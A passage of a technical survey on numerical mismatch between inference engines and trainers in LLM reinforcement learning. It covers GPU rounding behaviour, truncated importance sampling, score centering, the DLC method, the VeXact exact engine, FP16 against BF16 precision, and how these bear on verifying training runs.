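None of these properties necessarily holds on another type of GPU. Thinking Machines Lab warns that even a kernel that always repeats its results on one machine may give different ones on other hardware or with another version of PyTorch. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), PyTorch's guarantee for its deterministic mode covers only one release on one platform.

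Identical weights give different numbers partly because software cannot control how tensor cores add. *Hawkeye* (2026) worked out their behaviour from carefully chosen inputs. On NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, a tensor core adds 16 products and the running total in one stage, with 25 bits of internal precision. On the older Ampere GPUs, such as the A100, it uses two stages and 24 bits. A kernel will therefore round differently on the two generations even if its instruction order is fixed.

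*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) compared three GPUs. On tensor cores, the A100 and L40S gave matching results in all nine test cases, and the H100's results differed from theirs in all nine. The paper attributes the match to an instruction that the A100 and L40S happen to share, not to any guarantee. When the kernels replaced tensor cores with ordinary multiply-and-add instructions that follow the IEEE floating-point standard, all three GPUs gave identical bits in every case. This makes results portable, but matrix multiplication is slower without tensor cores.

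A relation for a normal run therefore has to name the type of GPU along with the kernels. A verifier would need that type of GPU or a software simulation of it, such as the one MIRI built. Developers would also have to be careful about mixing hardware within a run, because p and q would differ again if they sampled on A100s and trained on H100s, even with the same kernels.

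## Theory of the biased gradient and its corrections

Developers can keep the fast kernels and change the update formula to account for the difference between p and q, instead of making the two programs agree. To do this, they need to know how the mismatch affects the gradient.

### The bias at one position

Take one position in a rollout. Let pᵥ and qᵥ be the probabilities that the trainer and the inference engine give to token v there, and let aᵥ be the average advantage of responses that continue with v. If the token came from the trainer's distribution, the position's expected contribution to the gradient would be

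Σᵥ pᵥ aᵥ ∇ log pᵥ

In practice the engine draws the token, so the expected contribution is

Σᵥ qᵥ aᵥ ∇ log pᵥ

The bias is the difference between the two sums. Sampling more rollouts does not reduce it, because it is an error in the estimate's expected value.

The bias is easiest to see when every response has an advantage of 1. There is then nothing to learn, so the expected update should be zero. Since pᵥ ∇ log pᵥ equals ∇pᵥ, the first sum is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1, so the sum is zero. The second sum does not cancel. In the earlier example, the trainer gave three tokens probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Suppose the engine gives them 0.655, 0.250 and 0.095. The expected update with respect to the logits is q − p, which is −0.010, +0.005 and +0.005. The trainer moves toward the engine's probabilities even though all three tokens have the same advantage.

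Multiplying each sampled token's gradient by p/q removes the bias at this position:

Σᵥ qᵥ (pᵥ/qᵥ) aᵥ ∇ log pᵥ = Σᵥ pᵥ aᵥ ∇ log pᵥ

This is importance sampling, a standard method for estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another. It works as long as the engine can draw every token that the trainer can.

Suppose the trainer gives a token probability p = 0.30 and the sampling engine gives it q = 0.25. Its weight is p/q = 1.2. In 100 draws, the engine picks the token about 25 times, which the weight corrects to 25 × 1.2 = 30, the number expected from the trainer. Another token has p = 0.90 and q = 0.10, so its weight is 9. The average is again correct, but it depends on about ten draws that each count nine times, which makes the gradient noisy. Developers therefore usually cap the weight. A cap of 2 leaves the first weight at 1.2 and cuts the second from 9 to 2. The second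 token then counts as if the trainer had drawn it 20 times in 100 instead of 90, so much of the bias returns. If the vocabulary contains only this token and one other, the cap reduces the mean squared weight, which largely determines the noise, from 8.1 to 0.4.

The program must also treat the weight as a constant when it differentiates. Otherwise, as Li (2025) shows in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, the product rule adds a term, log p times the gradient of the weight, that is not part of the gradient of the expected reward.

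### Truncated importance sampling

Yao and colleagues introduced the capped weight to language-model training in August 2025, after measuring the gap between vLLM's and FSDP's token probabilities. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, a dense model, on four servers with eight H100 GPUs each. Although both programs held the same parameters, vLLM gave some tokens a probability of 1 while FSDP gave them 0.

*On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* describes a first attempt to fix vLLM with two patches. One made vLLM return the probabilities it had actually used for sampling, which its newer version did not do. The other computed the model's last layer, which produces the logits, in 32 bits. The paper reports that the patches reduced the mismatch but did not eliminate it.

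They then left the gap in place and multiplied each token's gradient by min(p/q, C), where C is the cap. This method, truncated importance sampling, improved the training of the 32-billion-parameter model. Developers soon added it to several frameworks, including verl, slime and OpenRLHF.

The benefit of the correction depended on the size of the gap. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model with smaller differences, it did not always help, though it did no harm. On grade-school mathematics, the mismatch hardly mattered even for the 32-billion-parameter model. Yao and colleagues also tested the correction with 8-bit rollouts, which raised the largest difference in probability from about 0.4 to about 1 in a small model trained on grade-school problems. In the 32-billion-parameter model, 8-bit rollouts with the correction performed as well as corrected BF16 rollouts and better than uncorrected ones.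 Rollouts took about 70 percent of that model's training time, so quantizing them was a considerable advantage.

Yao and colleagues compared the two programs on 512 training prompts to see what widens the gap. The largest difference within a response grew with the response's length and with how differently the programs split the model across GPUs. Changing only the sampling engine did not close the gap.

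Many developers use PPO, an algorithm that makes several updates from the same batch of rollouts, and there the weight has to go in the right place. PPO multiplies each token's gradient by the ratio of its current probability to its probability before the batch. It drops tokens whose ratio has already moved too far in the direction of the update, with typical limits of 0.8 and 1.2. Yao and colleagues compared four ways to handle the mismatch within PPO:

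- Using the trainer's own earlier probability as the denominator ignores q, and the variety of the model's outputs can collapse. Li (2025), in *Rollout Correction*, calls this a common mistake in reinforcement learning software.
- Using q as the denominator mixes the mismatch with the policy's movement. The token with p = 0.30 and q = 0.25 is already at the upper limit of 1.2 before the first update.
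- Keeping PPO's ratio and adding a separate, uncapped weight for the mismatch amplifies the noise in the gradient and can crash training.
- Adding the same weight with a cap is truncated importance sampling. It was the only one of the four that worked consistently in tests on a 0.5-billion-parameter model.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much noise an uncapped weight can add. In a mixture-of-experts model after reinforcement learning, their bound on the squared error of the gradient was more than 20 times as large with the exact weight as with no weight. They also found that a fixed cap mostly affects tokens about which the model is uncertain. The odds of a token are its probability divided by the probability of all other tokens. If r is the trainer's odds divided by the engine's odds, then

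p/q = p + (1 − p) · r

The token with p = 0.30 and q = 0.25 has r = 1.286 and a weight of 1.2. At p = 0.90, the same r gives a weight of only 1.03. The typical spread of r barely changed with the model's confidence, so Yu and colleagues limit r itself. Limiting r to 2 caps the weight at 1.7 when p = 0.30 and at 1.1 when p = 0.90. Of the methods they compared, this version had the highest average score across five mathematics benchmarks on each of three mixture-of-experts models.

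### One weight per token or one per response

The derivation so far took the preceding text as given, but the engine sampled that text too. Suppose the engine starts a response with token A 50 percent of the time, while the trainer would do so 60 percent of the time. A token-level weight on the second token corrects its probability given A, but A still comes first in only 50 percent of rollouts. To correct for this, the second token's gradient would also need the first token's weight of 1.2, and the thousandth token's gradient would also need the weights of all 999 tokens before it.

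The average advantage aᵥ raises a similar problem, because it depends on how the response continues after the token, and the engine writes the continuation. If the reward comes at the end, an exact correction has to multiply the ratios for the whole response:

w(y) = p(y₁)/q(y₁) × p(y₂)/q(y₂) × … × p(y_T)/q(y_T)

Here T is the number of tokens, and each token's probability is conditional on the text before it. Every token's gradient gets the same weight w(y).

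Li and Liu (2025) compare the two kinds of weight by how much they limit a training step's progress. Bias pushes the step in the wrong direction, and variance requires smaller steps. The whole-response weight has no bias, but its variance can grow exponentially with length. If the mean squared token weight is 1.001 at every position, the mean squared weight of a 10,000-token response is about 22,000. Token-level weights have much less variance, but their bias can be up to the order of T²Δ, where T is the number of tokens in the response and Δ is the largest distance between the two programs' next-token distributions at any position. The factor T² arises because the two programs' distributions over the first t tokens can differ by up to about tΔ, and these differences add up over the whole response.

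For a response of 10,000 tokens, T²Δ is 10,000 even if Δ is only 0.0001, which is too large to provide a useful guarantee. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the classical T² bounds vacuous for long responses and derives tighter ones. All of these bounds are worst-case, and the actual bias may be far smaller.

Li and Liu recommend whole-response weights with a cap when the mismatch is large. This reduces the variance but can treat long responses unfairly. In Li's example, the average ratio is 1.1 per token, so the weight is 2.6 for a 10-token response but about 13,780 for a 100-token response with the same mismatch per token. A rule that rejects responses with large weights would therefore discourage long reasoning. Taking the T-th root of a T-token response's weight gives the geometric mean of the token ratios and removes the effect of length.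 A developer can then reject responses whose mean lies outside a narrow range, such as 0.999 to 1.001. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), who proposed this filter, note that DeepSeek-V3.2 uses it. The filter removes responses with a large mismatch but does not reweight the rest.

### Separating policy lag from numerical discrepancy

All of these weights use the total ratio p/q, which combines policy lag and numerical discrepancy. Li and colleagues separate the two with p₀, the trainer's probability at the engine's weights. Suppose p = 0.30, p₀ = 0.26 and q = 0.25. Then

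p/q = (p/p₀) × (p₀/q) = 1.154 × 1.04 = 1.2

The first factor is the policy lag and the second is the numerical discrepancy. Their logarithms add up to the total error of 0.182. To compute p₀, the trainer has to keep the old weights and run another forward pass.

In October 2026, Li and colleagues used this split to follow both parts through short training runs. They trained Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Training ran for 40 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. The engine held one of four sets of weights: the current weights in BF16, a quantized FP8 copy of them, the initial weights, or a quantized copy of the initial weights. The last two are called stale because the engine never received the trainer's updates.

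With the quantized engine, the numerical discrepancy stayed at about 0.02 in log-probability per token, or roughly 2 percent. With the stale engine, the policy lag grew a hundredfold. Li and colleagues explain the growth as a feedback loop. An imperfect correction leaves bias in the update, and the biased update moves the trainer further from the engine's old weights. The added distance increases the lag and the bias at the next step. The numerical discrepancy does not depend on how far the trainer has moved, so it biases every step by about the same amount.

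Other work finds that the mismatch also changes when the engine holds current weights. *AIS* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the mismatch from quantized rollouts varies during training. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that mismatch and gradient noise increased together as training progressed. A run of 40 steps may be too short to show such slow changes.

The same experiments suggest that leaving the preceding text uncorrected matters less than the worst-case bounds allow. With the quantized engine, the two programs' log-probabilities for a long response differed by a total of 8.9, or a factor of about 7,300 in probability, but the bias that remained after correction was no larger than the ordinary noise in the gradient. A difference in probability biases the gradient only if it is correlated with the advantages and the token gradients, and these differences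 apparently were not.

### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, correct the gradient by subtraction instead of using a ratio. They call the gradient of a token's log-probability its score, and split the expected update at one position into two terms:

Σᵥ qᵥ aᵥ ∇ log pᵥ = ā · Σᵥ qᵥ ∇ log pᵥ + Cov(a, ∇ log p)

where ā is the average advantage over the engine's distribution. The covariance is the useful part, because it depends on which tokens led to better results. The other term, the drift, depends on the advantages only through their average. In the example where every advantage was 1, the covariance was zero and the whole update of −0.010, +0.005 and +0.005 was drift.

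When the average advantage is positive, drift pulls the trainer toward the engine, much as imitation training would. Imitating a fixed model is harmless because the trainer eventually matches it. But the engine is a slightly distorted copy of the trainer and receives the trainer's new weights after the update. If the engine tends to give a token a higher probability than the trainer does, the trainer raises its own probability for that token, the copied weights raise the engine's too, and the gap remains at the next step. Marek and Ryabinin use this loop to explain why supervised training on another model's text is stable while reinforcement learning can fail because of small numerical differences.

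In their account, even a fixed numerical discrepancy can therefore do growing damage. This is compatible with the constant discrepancy that Li and colleagues measured, because errors of the same size in the same direction add up.

Drift remains after GRPO subtracts the group mean. The subtraction makes the advantages average to zero over all responses to a prompt, but not at each position within a response. The average advantage is positive after a correct intermediate step and negative after a mistake, so drift is present at the positions where there is something to learn.

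Score centering subtracts the engine's average score at each position, so that a token's contribution becomes

A · (∇ log p(yₜ) − Σᵥ qᵥ ∇ log pᵥ)

The subtraction replaces the trainer's probabilities with the engine's in the softmax gradient with respect to the logits. If the engine draws the second token in the example, the ordinary gradient is −0.665, +0.755 and −0.090, and the centered one is −0.655, +0.750 and −0.095.

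The result still differs from the gradient that training without a mismatch would give, because the remaining covariance is averaged over q instead of p. An uncapped importance weight would correct both terms at the position, while a capped one brings part of the drift back. Unlike a ratio, the subtracted term does not depend on which token the engine drew and cannot become very large on a rare token.

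Computing the average score exactly requires the sampling engine's probability for every token in the vocabulary. For Qwen3, these probabilities take about 608 kilobytes per position, or 20 terabytes for 1,024 rollouts of 32,000 tokens. Marek and Ryabinin store only the probabilities of the 128 most probable tokens and use the trainer's probabilities for the rest, rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. In their tests, this worked as well as storing the full distribution.

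Marek and Ryabinin tested score centering on Qwen3-30B-A3B, using increasingly coarse quantization for the rollouts. With FP8, even uncorrected training was stable. With a 4-bit floating-point KV cache, score centering reached 52 percent training accuracy and truncated importance sampling reached 51 percent, while uncorrected training collapsed. With 8-bit integer weights and a 4-bit integer cache, score centering reached 30 percent, truncated importance sampling 12 percent, and every other method less than 5 percent. They chose such severe settings to see differences within a few hundred steps. They expect a mild mismatch to cause the same problem over a longer run, but did not test this at full scale.

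### A combined correction in 40-step runs

Score centering works less well with old weights, because the covariance under q becomes a poor substitute for the covariance under p. Li and colleagues therefore treat the two parts of the mismatch differently in a method they call the discrepancy-lag correction (DLC). It has three components:

- A weight of p/p₀ corrects the policy lag, with PPO's limits of 0.8 and 1.2. A token with negative advantage also drops out if its ratio exceeds 3.
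- A centering term removes the drift from the numerical discrepancy. It is the engine's average of the weighted scores at that position, again estimated from the top 128 tokens.
- The trainer copies its weights to the engine when the lag weights become too uneven. The test for this is the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the mean squared weight. If it is one half, 1,000 tokens provide about as much information as 500 equally weighted ones.

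To compare the corrections, Li and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each trained model and one trained without the mismatch. They divided it by the divergence between two independent runs without the mismatch, so a deviation near 1 is no larger than the ordinary difference between runs. The table gives this deviation for Qwen3-0.6B after 40 steps, followed by accuracy on 64 test problems. The untrained model solved 8.2 percent of attempts, and training without the mismatch raised this to 46.5 percent.

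| Correction | Quantized engine | Stale engine | Quantized and stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7; 26.4% | 345; 0.2% | 107; 0.2% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 0.74; 43.2% | 4.50; 20.9% | 3.91; 27.1% |
| Score centering | 0.80; 46.5% | 31.7; 12.2% | 28.1; 18.4% |
| Importance sampling with centering | 1.11; 46.0% | 2.10; 32.0% | 2.61; 30.5% |
| DLC | not run | 1.93; 31.7% | 2.17; 30.3% |

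When the discrepancy was purely numerical, score centering alone recovered the accuracy of normal training. DLC has no separate result in this case because it reduces to score centering when there is no lag. When the sampler used old weights, no correction came close to normal accuracy within 40 steps, and DLC performed about the same as importance sampling with centering.

DLC had a clearer advantage on Qwen3-1.7B with the stale engine, where it reached 51.9 percent while truncated importance sampling fell to 0.5 percent. Normal training reached 57.6 percent. When truncated importance sampling used the same rule as DLC for copying weights, it averaged 36.6 percent, because one of its three runs collapsed. DLC copied the weights only once in each run.

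Without that one copy, two of the three DLC runs fell below the untrained model's accuracy, although their measured deviation remained normal. Li and colleagues had measured the deviation on text from the initial model, but the trainer had shifted toward responses that model would almost never write. A correction that uses only sampled tokens cannot fix errors in text the engine does not sample. The uncorrected preceding text mattered a great deal in these runs, unlike in the runs with a quantized engine.

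Li and Liu argued that token-level bias is tolerable when it comes only from weight updates, which the algorithm can limit, but dangerous when it comes from the engine's numerics. In these runs, old weights did more damage than quantization. But an engine that misses 40 updates in a row is an extreme case, and their argument assumes that the algorithm keeps the lag small.

A test on Qwen3-8B, with one run per method, gives another reason to be cautious about the deviation measure. Score centering had a deviation of 89 and reached 51.4 percent accuracy, while DLC had a deviation of only 3.1 and reached 49.6 percent. DLC was also slower than truncated importance sampling on Qwen3-1.7B, taking 113 seconds per step compared with 53, mainly because of the extra forward pass. A redundant calculation in the software accounted for about 19 seconds of this. Reporting the top 128 tokens doubled the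 generation time, whereas in Marek and Ryabinin's own software it added less than 1 percent to the whole run.

### The corrected update as an exact statement

The relation in the first section failed because it used one function, π, for both sampling and differentiation. A corrected update already keeps the two apart. With truncated importance sampling and one rollout, the update condition becomes

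θ′ = θ + α · A · Σₜ min(pₜ/qₜ, 2) · ∇ log pₜ

where the weight is a constant for differentiation. The tokens and their sampling probabilities qₜ are recorded data. The trainer computes pₜ and its gradient from those tokens and θ. Once the relation fixes the trainer's kernels and order of additions, including those of the backward pass, the right-hand side has one exact value, and an honest developer's new weights match it bit for bit. The condition does not require p and q to be equal, so the developer can keep the fast inference engine.

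The relation being proved has to include every step of the correction. According to Li's guide, verl limits the logarithm of the ratio to between −20 and 20, takes the exponential, applies a cap of 2 by default, and sets the weights of padding tokens to zero, in that order. It can then rescale all weights in a batch to average 1, which makes each token's weight depend on all the others. The number format of the recorded probabilities also matters. In one test by Yu and colleagues, the cap for confident tokens was finer than the precision of the stored log-probabilities, and average accuracy fell from 34.8 to 29.0 percent.

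More elaborate corrections need more data in the witness. Truncated importance sampling needs one probability per token. Score centering also needs the top 128 tokens and their probabilities at every position, which take up about 34 gigabytes for the 1,024 long rollouts above if each entry is 32 bits. DLC further requires a commitment to the older weights and a proof of the forward pass that computes p₀.

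A proof of this condition would show that the developer applied the formula, but not that the formula gives a good gradient. Researchers disagree about what the gradient should aim for. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the real objective is to improve the policy that the inference engine runs. A relation can fit either view if it specifies which program computes each probability.

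The update condition takes the rollout and its sampling probabilities as given, so it does not rule out invented values of q or the handwritten responses mentioned earlier. The verifier needs separate evidence that an inference engine with the committed weights drew those tokens with those probabilities.

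## Training experiments that isolate the mismatch

A reinforcement learning run may improve for hundreds of steps and then lose most of its reward. Numerical mismatch is one possible cause, but a learning rate that is too high or a reward that the model can exploit may have the same effect. To measure the damage from the mismatch, an experimenter needs a second run with the same settings and no mismatch.

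### Replacing vLLM with an exact engine

VeXact makes such a run possible. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* describes it as a small rollout engine for verl whose log-probabilities match FSDP's bit for bit. Both programs use the same model code, from Hugging Face's Transformers library, and the trainer loads VeXact's kernels at startup. The kernels are batch-invariant, and the engine does not split attention sums while decoding. VeXact's developers also wrote a batch-invariant kernel for expert layers so they could test mixture-of-experts models.

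When vLLM generated the rollouts instead, the two programs gave most tokens nearly the same probability. In a run of Qwen3-1.7B, the average gap in log-probability was small, but the largest gaps were close to 1.0, meaning one program gave the token about 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

The first experiments used REINFORCE because it makes only one update per batch and has no clipping that could hide the effect of the mismatch. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, trained on competition mathematics with responses of up to 20,480 tokens. With vLLM, the run improved until about step 280, after which the reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 in training and from 0.293 to 0.067 on AIME 2024. With VeXact, the run kept improving and reached a reward of 0.753 in training and 0.534 on AIME 2024. Qwen3-1.7B, a dense model, showed the same pattern on an easier set of problems.

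These runs are strong evidence that the discrepancy can cause a collapse. They do not show which part of it is responsible, because vLLM differs from the trainer in its kernels, its order of additions and where it rounds, and VeXact removes all these differences at once.

### Two choices for the old probability

GRPO usually makes several updates from each batch of rollouts, four in these experiments. Like PPO, it limits the ratio of each token's current probability to its old one, and the old probability can come from either the trainer or the sampling engine. With recomputation, the trainer runs the old weights over the finished text to compute p₀. With bypass, the trainer uses q, the probability the engine returned when it drew the token.

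Training Qwen3-1.7B with vLLM failed under both recomputation and bypass. With VeXact, where p₀ and q are equal, the training reward stayed near 0.93. With vLLM and recomputation, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, then dropped to almost zero by about step 1,665. With vLLM and bypass, it declined to about 0.4 but did not reach zero. The loss showed no large spikes that could have warned a developer.

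With recomputation, every token's ratio starts at exactly 1, so the first update looks as if the trainer itself had sampled the text. The KL divergence between the current policy and the old one, a common monitoring measure, was little help because both of its probabilities come from the trainer. It stayed close to the VeXact run's value for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. When the experimenters also evaluated the loss with the engine's probabilities, they found an error that does not average out over many tokens, because it depended on the sign of the advantage and was larger for tokens with negative advantages.

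Bypass uses the right denominator, but it still follows the gradient of log p. The paper's explanation is that an update can improve the trainer's function without improving the engine's. To test this, the experimenters recomputed the log-probabilities of tokens after the model trained on them. A token with a positive advantage should become more likely, and one with a negative advantage less likely. During the first ten steps on grade-school mathematics problems, the probabilities of 17.3 percent of tokens moved in the wrong direction with vLLM, compared with none with VeXact.

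The zero is surprising because one update adds up the gradients of many tokens that share the same weights, so even exact arithmetic should sometimes move a token's probability in the wrong direction. The 17.3 percent figure fits the explanation, but it is weaker evidence than the reward curves.

Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) found a more specific way for bypass to fail. Its test task rewarded Qwen3-0.6B for short responses, so the best response was to stop immediately, which a working algorithm should learn within a few steps. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, training succeeded when the trainer and the engine both computed in 32 bits, and also when both computed in BF16 and the optimizer kept its weights in 32 bits. It failed when the trainer computed in 32 bits and the engine in BF16, even though the trainer was more precise than in the BF16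 run that succeeded.

The average gap in log-probability in the failed run was 0.076, but some tokens had much larger gaps. A gap of 0.19 gives a probability ratio of about 1.21, which is above the usual clipping limit of 1.2. If the token's advantage is positive, the algorithm drops its gradient as if the policy had moved too far, even though no update has changed the policy. Hugging Face calls this phantom clipping. Each update improved the engine's policy about 5.5 times as much in the matched BF16 run as in the failed run. Raising the learning rate tenfold also made the mismatched run succeed, so the harm from the gap depended on the learning rate.

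### Corrections that follow the exact run

The VeXact experiments also tested whether corrections can make up for the mismatch. One group of methods rejected whole responses whose mismatch was too large. These methods worked better when they measured the mismatch with p₀/q, which compares the two programs at the same weights, than with p/q, which also includes changes in the policy since sampling.

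The best methods combined this rejection with truncated importance sampling, with each token's weight capped at 2. Their rewards stayed close to those of the VeXact run. With recomputation, multiplying GRPO's ratio p/p₀ by the token weight p₀/q gives p/q, which has the engine's probability in the denominator, as in bypass. The rejection then removes responses in which many smaller differences add up.

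Stable training probably does not require bitwise equality, since the corrected runs did about as well as the exact one despite a remaining discrepancy. However, the corrected runs also discarded some rollouts, and a developer without an exact run for comparison would find it hard to tell whether the thresholds were right.

The experimenters repeated the GRPO comparison between vLLM and VeXact with two more random seeds, a second mathematics dataset and Llama-3.2-1B, and training with VeXact remained stable each time. The result therefore does not depend on a single run, but all the tasks were mathematical.

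### FP16 and the deployment gap

In October 2025, Qi and colleagues proposed a simpler remedy, switching both programs from BF16 to FP16. FP16 has five exponent bits and ten fraction bits, while BF16 has eight and seven. Between 256 and 512, neighbouring FP16 numbers are 0.25 apart, so FP16 can store 257 exactly, and adding 256, 1 and 1 in either order gives 258. The two programs still round differently, but each rounding error is about eight times smaller.

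FP16's disadvantage is its narrower range. Its largest number is about 65,500, and very small gradients can become zero. Training software compensates by multiplying the loss by a large factor before computing the gradients, then dividing the gradients by the same factor.

Qi and colleagues first compared the two formats without any training. Over whole responses, the gap between the programs' log-probabilities was about 24 times smaller with FP16. They then built a test in which failure would be easy to recognize. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B answered every problem in the MATH dataset 40 times, and they kept the 1,460 problems it solved between 20 and 80 percent of the time. Because the model could already solve each of these problems some of the time, a sound algorithm should bring training accuracy close to 100 percent.

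In BF16, ordinary GRPO peaked at 73 percent in verl and 84 percent in Oat, another framework, and then collapsed. Token-level truncated importance sampling delayed the collapse and raised the peaks to 82 and 88 percent. The only BF16 correction that remained stable discarded responses with a large importance weight over the whole response. It reached 95 percent, compared with 99 percent for FP16. On AIME 2024, it reached 34 percent, compared with 39 percent for FP16. With FP16, the choice of algorithm made almost no difference.

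A separate test varied the precision of the trainer and the sampling engine. Training was stable with the trainer in BF16 and the engine in 32-bit precision, but generation took nearly three times as long. Using FP16 in both was just as stable, without the slowdown. Qi and colleagues also found an advantage for FP16 on a 14-billion-parameter dense model, on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with three algorithms, and on a 3-billion-parameter model derived from Llama. The Llama-derived model's BF16 run became unstable after about 150 steps.

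They attribute part of the remaining difference in accuracy to a deployment gap. Importance weights correct the gradient for the trainer's policy, but users receive text from an inference engine. Suppose one set of model parameters would score 80 percent under the trainer and 76 percent under the engine, while another would score 79 and 78. Optimizing only the trainer's score would select the first set, although users would get better results from the second.

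The argument is sound, but the experiment does not establish how large the gap is. The stable BF16 run used noisy whole-response weights, which slowed its learning and may explain its lower accuracy. Before training, the number format had little effect on the model's scores. With a budget of 32,000 tokens, the same model solved 29.9 percent of AIME 2024 problems in BF16, 30.9 percent in FP16 and 28.4 percent in 32-bit precision.

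In *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, Liang and colleagues aim to improve the engine's policy directly. They estimate the gap after each update and use the estimate to decide whether to accept the new weights. With FP8 rollouts, this improved both stability and average reasoning scores.

### Other effects of FP16

Switching from BF16 to FP16 changes how the weights are rounded as well as the size of the mismatch, because in mixed-precision training the optimizer keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights while the trainer and engine both compute with a 16-bit copy. Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, compared the two formats after making the trainer's and engine's log-probabilities equal bit for bit. FP16 still needed fewer steps to reach a given reward.

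Their explanation is that small updates often disappear when the master weights are rounded. Near a typical weight of 0.025, a BF16 weight changes only after its master copy has moved by about 0.00006. A typical update is 0.000001, so a BF16 weight needs about 60 updates in the same direction to change, while an FP16 weight needs about eight. After the first four updates, 9.2 percent of the FP16 weights had changed, compared with 1.2 percent of the BF16 weights. When Nazemi and colleagues rounded each master weight up or down at random, with probabilities set by its distance to the two nearest BF16 values, BF16 learned as fast as FP16.

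Gao and Gao (2026) found in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* that this delay does not appear in the usual comparison between trainer and engine. Both programs compute with rounded weights, so their log-probabilities differed by only about 0.01 per token throughout training, while the gap between the master weights and the rounded copy grew to between 0.10 and 0.45. On logic puzzles, ordinary rounding ended with an average accuracy of 33 percent over three runs. Random rounding, with the trainer using the same rounded copy as the engine, averaged 57 percent over four runs, although one of them also fell sharply near the end.

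Some of the benefit that Qi and colleagues measured may therefore come from updates that take effect sooner. For a proof, the relation has to specify whether "the weights" means the master copy or the rounded one, and how the program rounds the master copy. If the rounding is random, the relation also has to include the random seed.

FP16 does not always prevent a collapse. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models, and an FP16 run collapsed much as their BF16 runs had. Halving the learning rate at regular intervals stabilized training in both formats. Token-level truncated importance sampling also prevented the collapse in BF16, whereas Qi and colleagues had found that it only delayed collapse. Zhang and colleagues made one update per batch instead of four, which may account for the difference.

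Other results are mixed:

- *Relax* (2026) compared the formats on Qwen3-4B. FP16 reduced the average gap in log-probability from 0.0122 to 0.0016 and sped up early learning, but the final rewards differed by less than 0.03.
- *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on AppWorld, where a model operates simulated apps. With FP16 and a separate fix to the rounding of log-probabilities, the variety of its outputs grew instead of collapsing. The test extends the evidence beyond mathematics but does not isolate the effect of FP16.
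- Unsloth's *FP16 vs BF16 for RL*, a guide from a maker of training software, reports more stable training with FP16. It also warns of an attention bug on A100 GPUs, which Qi and colleagues used for their main test, so the bug may have contributed to their BF16 collapses.

### Aligning where the programs round

In *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) investigated which numerical differences destabilize training. They first tested compilation, which fuses operations and so changes where a program rounds. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B in BF16 with all four combinations of compiled and uncompiled code in vLLM and the trainer. Training was stable when both programs were compiled or both were uncompiled, but collapsed when only one was compiled.

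This result also shows that the trainer does not need more precision, because turning off compilation in vLLM restored stability with the same uncompiled trainer. Nazemi and colleagues independently found the same thing on two small models. Their BF16 runs collapsed only when vLLM's compiler optimizations were on, and turning them off added less than 2 percent to the time per step.

Ke and colleagues then inspected the compiled code and found three regions where fusion had moved the rounding:

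- RoPE, which encodes each token's position by rotating the vectors that attention compares. In some models, the region includes a normalization step just before the rotation.
- SwiGLU, the activation function in the feed-forward layers, which multiplies two intermediate vectors together.
- The addition of a layer's input to its output, followed by RMSNorm.

vLLM's fused kernels keep the intermediate results in these regions in 32 bits and round only the final output to BF16. The uncompiled trainer rounded after each operation. Ke and colleagues changed the trainer to round where vLLM does and left everything else alone, including the matrix multiplication and attention kernels, so the two programs still disagreed slightly.

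They trained the same DeepSeek model and three Qwen3 models, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. With the default BF16 setup, training collapsed on all four. Aligning all three regions, aligning RoPE alone, and using a fully exact engine each prevented the collapse on every model. Aligning RoPE slowed the trainer's computation by only 0.9 to 2 percent.

For three of the models, they also measured the KL divergence between the engine and the trainer at fixed weights. The table gives the divergence per token, multiplied by 10,000.

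| Trainer | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B-Base | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default BF16 | 6.54 | 7.45 | 3.76 | Collapsed |
| RoPE aligned | 5.10 | 7.19 | 3.42 | Stable |
| All three regions aligned | 4.87 | 6.77 | 3.29 | Stable |

For Qwen3-1.7B, aligning RoPE reduced the average divergence by only 3.4 percent, yet training was stable with this change and collapsed without it. Aligning SwiGLU alone increased the divergence for two of the three models, even though it made the trainer more precise. Ke and colleagues suggest that errors in some places affect the updates much more than errors of the same size elsewhere. They did not test this explanation directly, and all four models were Qwen models trained on mathematics.

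### What the experiments mean for a tolerance

A proof or a replay check could accept small differences between p and q so that an honest developer would pass. The table below compares the runs that collapsed with stable runs in which some discrepancy remained.

| Source | Collapsed or degraded | Stable despite a discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| VeXact experiments | GRPO with recomputation or bypass | Token weights combined with rejection of responses |
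| Qi and colleagues | BF16, with or without token weights | BF16 with response-level filtering; FP16 |
| Ke and colleagues | Default BF16 on four models | BF16 with RoPE aligned |
| Nazemi and colleagues | BF16 with vLLM's compiler on | BF16 with the compiler off |
| Zhang and colleagues | BF16 and FP16 at a constant learning rate | BF16 with token weights; either format with a falling learning rate |
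| *Relax* | None | BF16 and FP16 |

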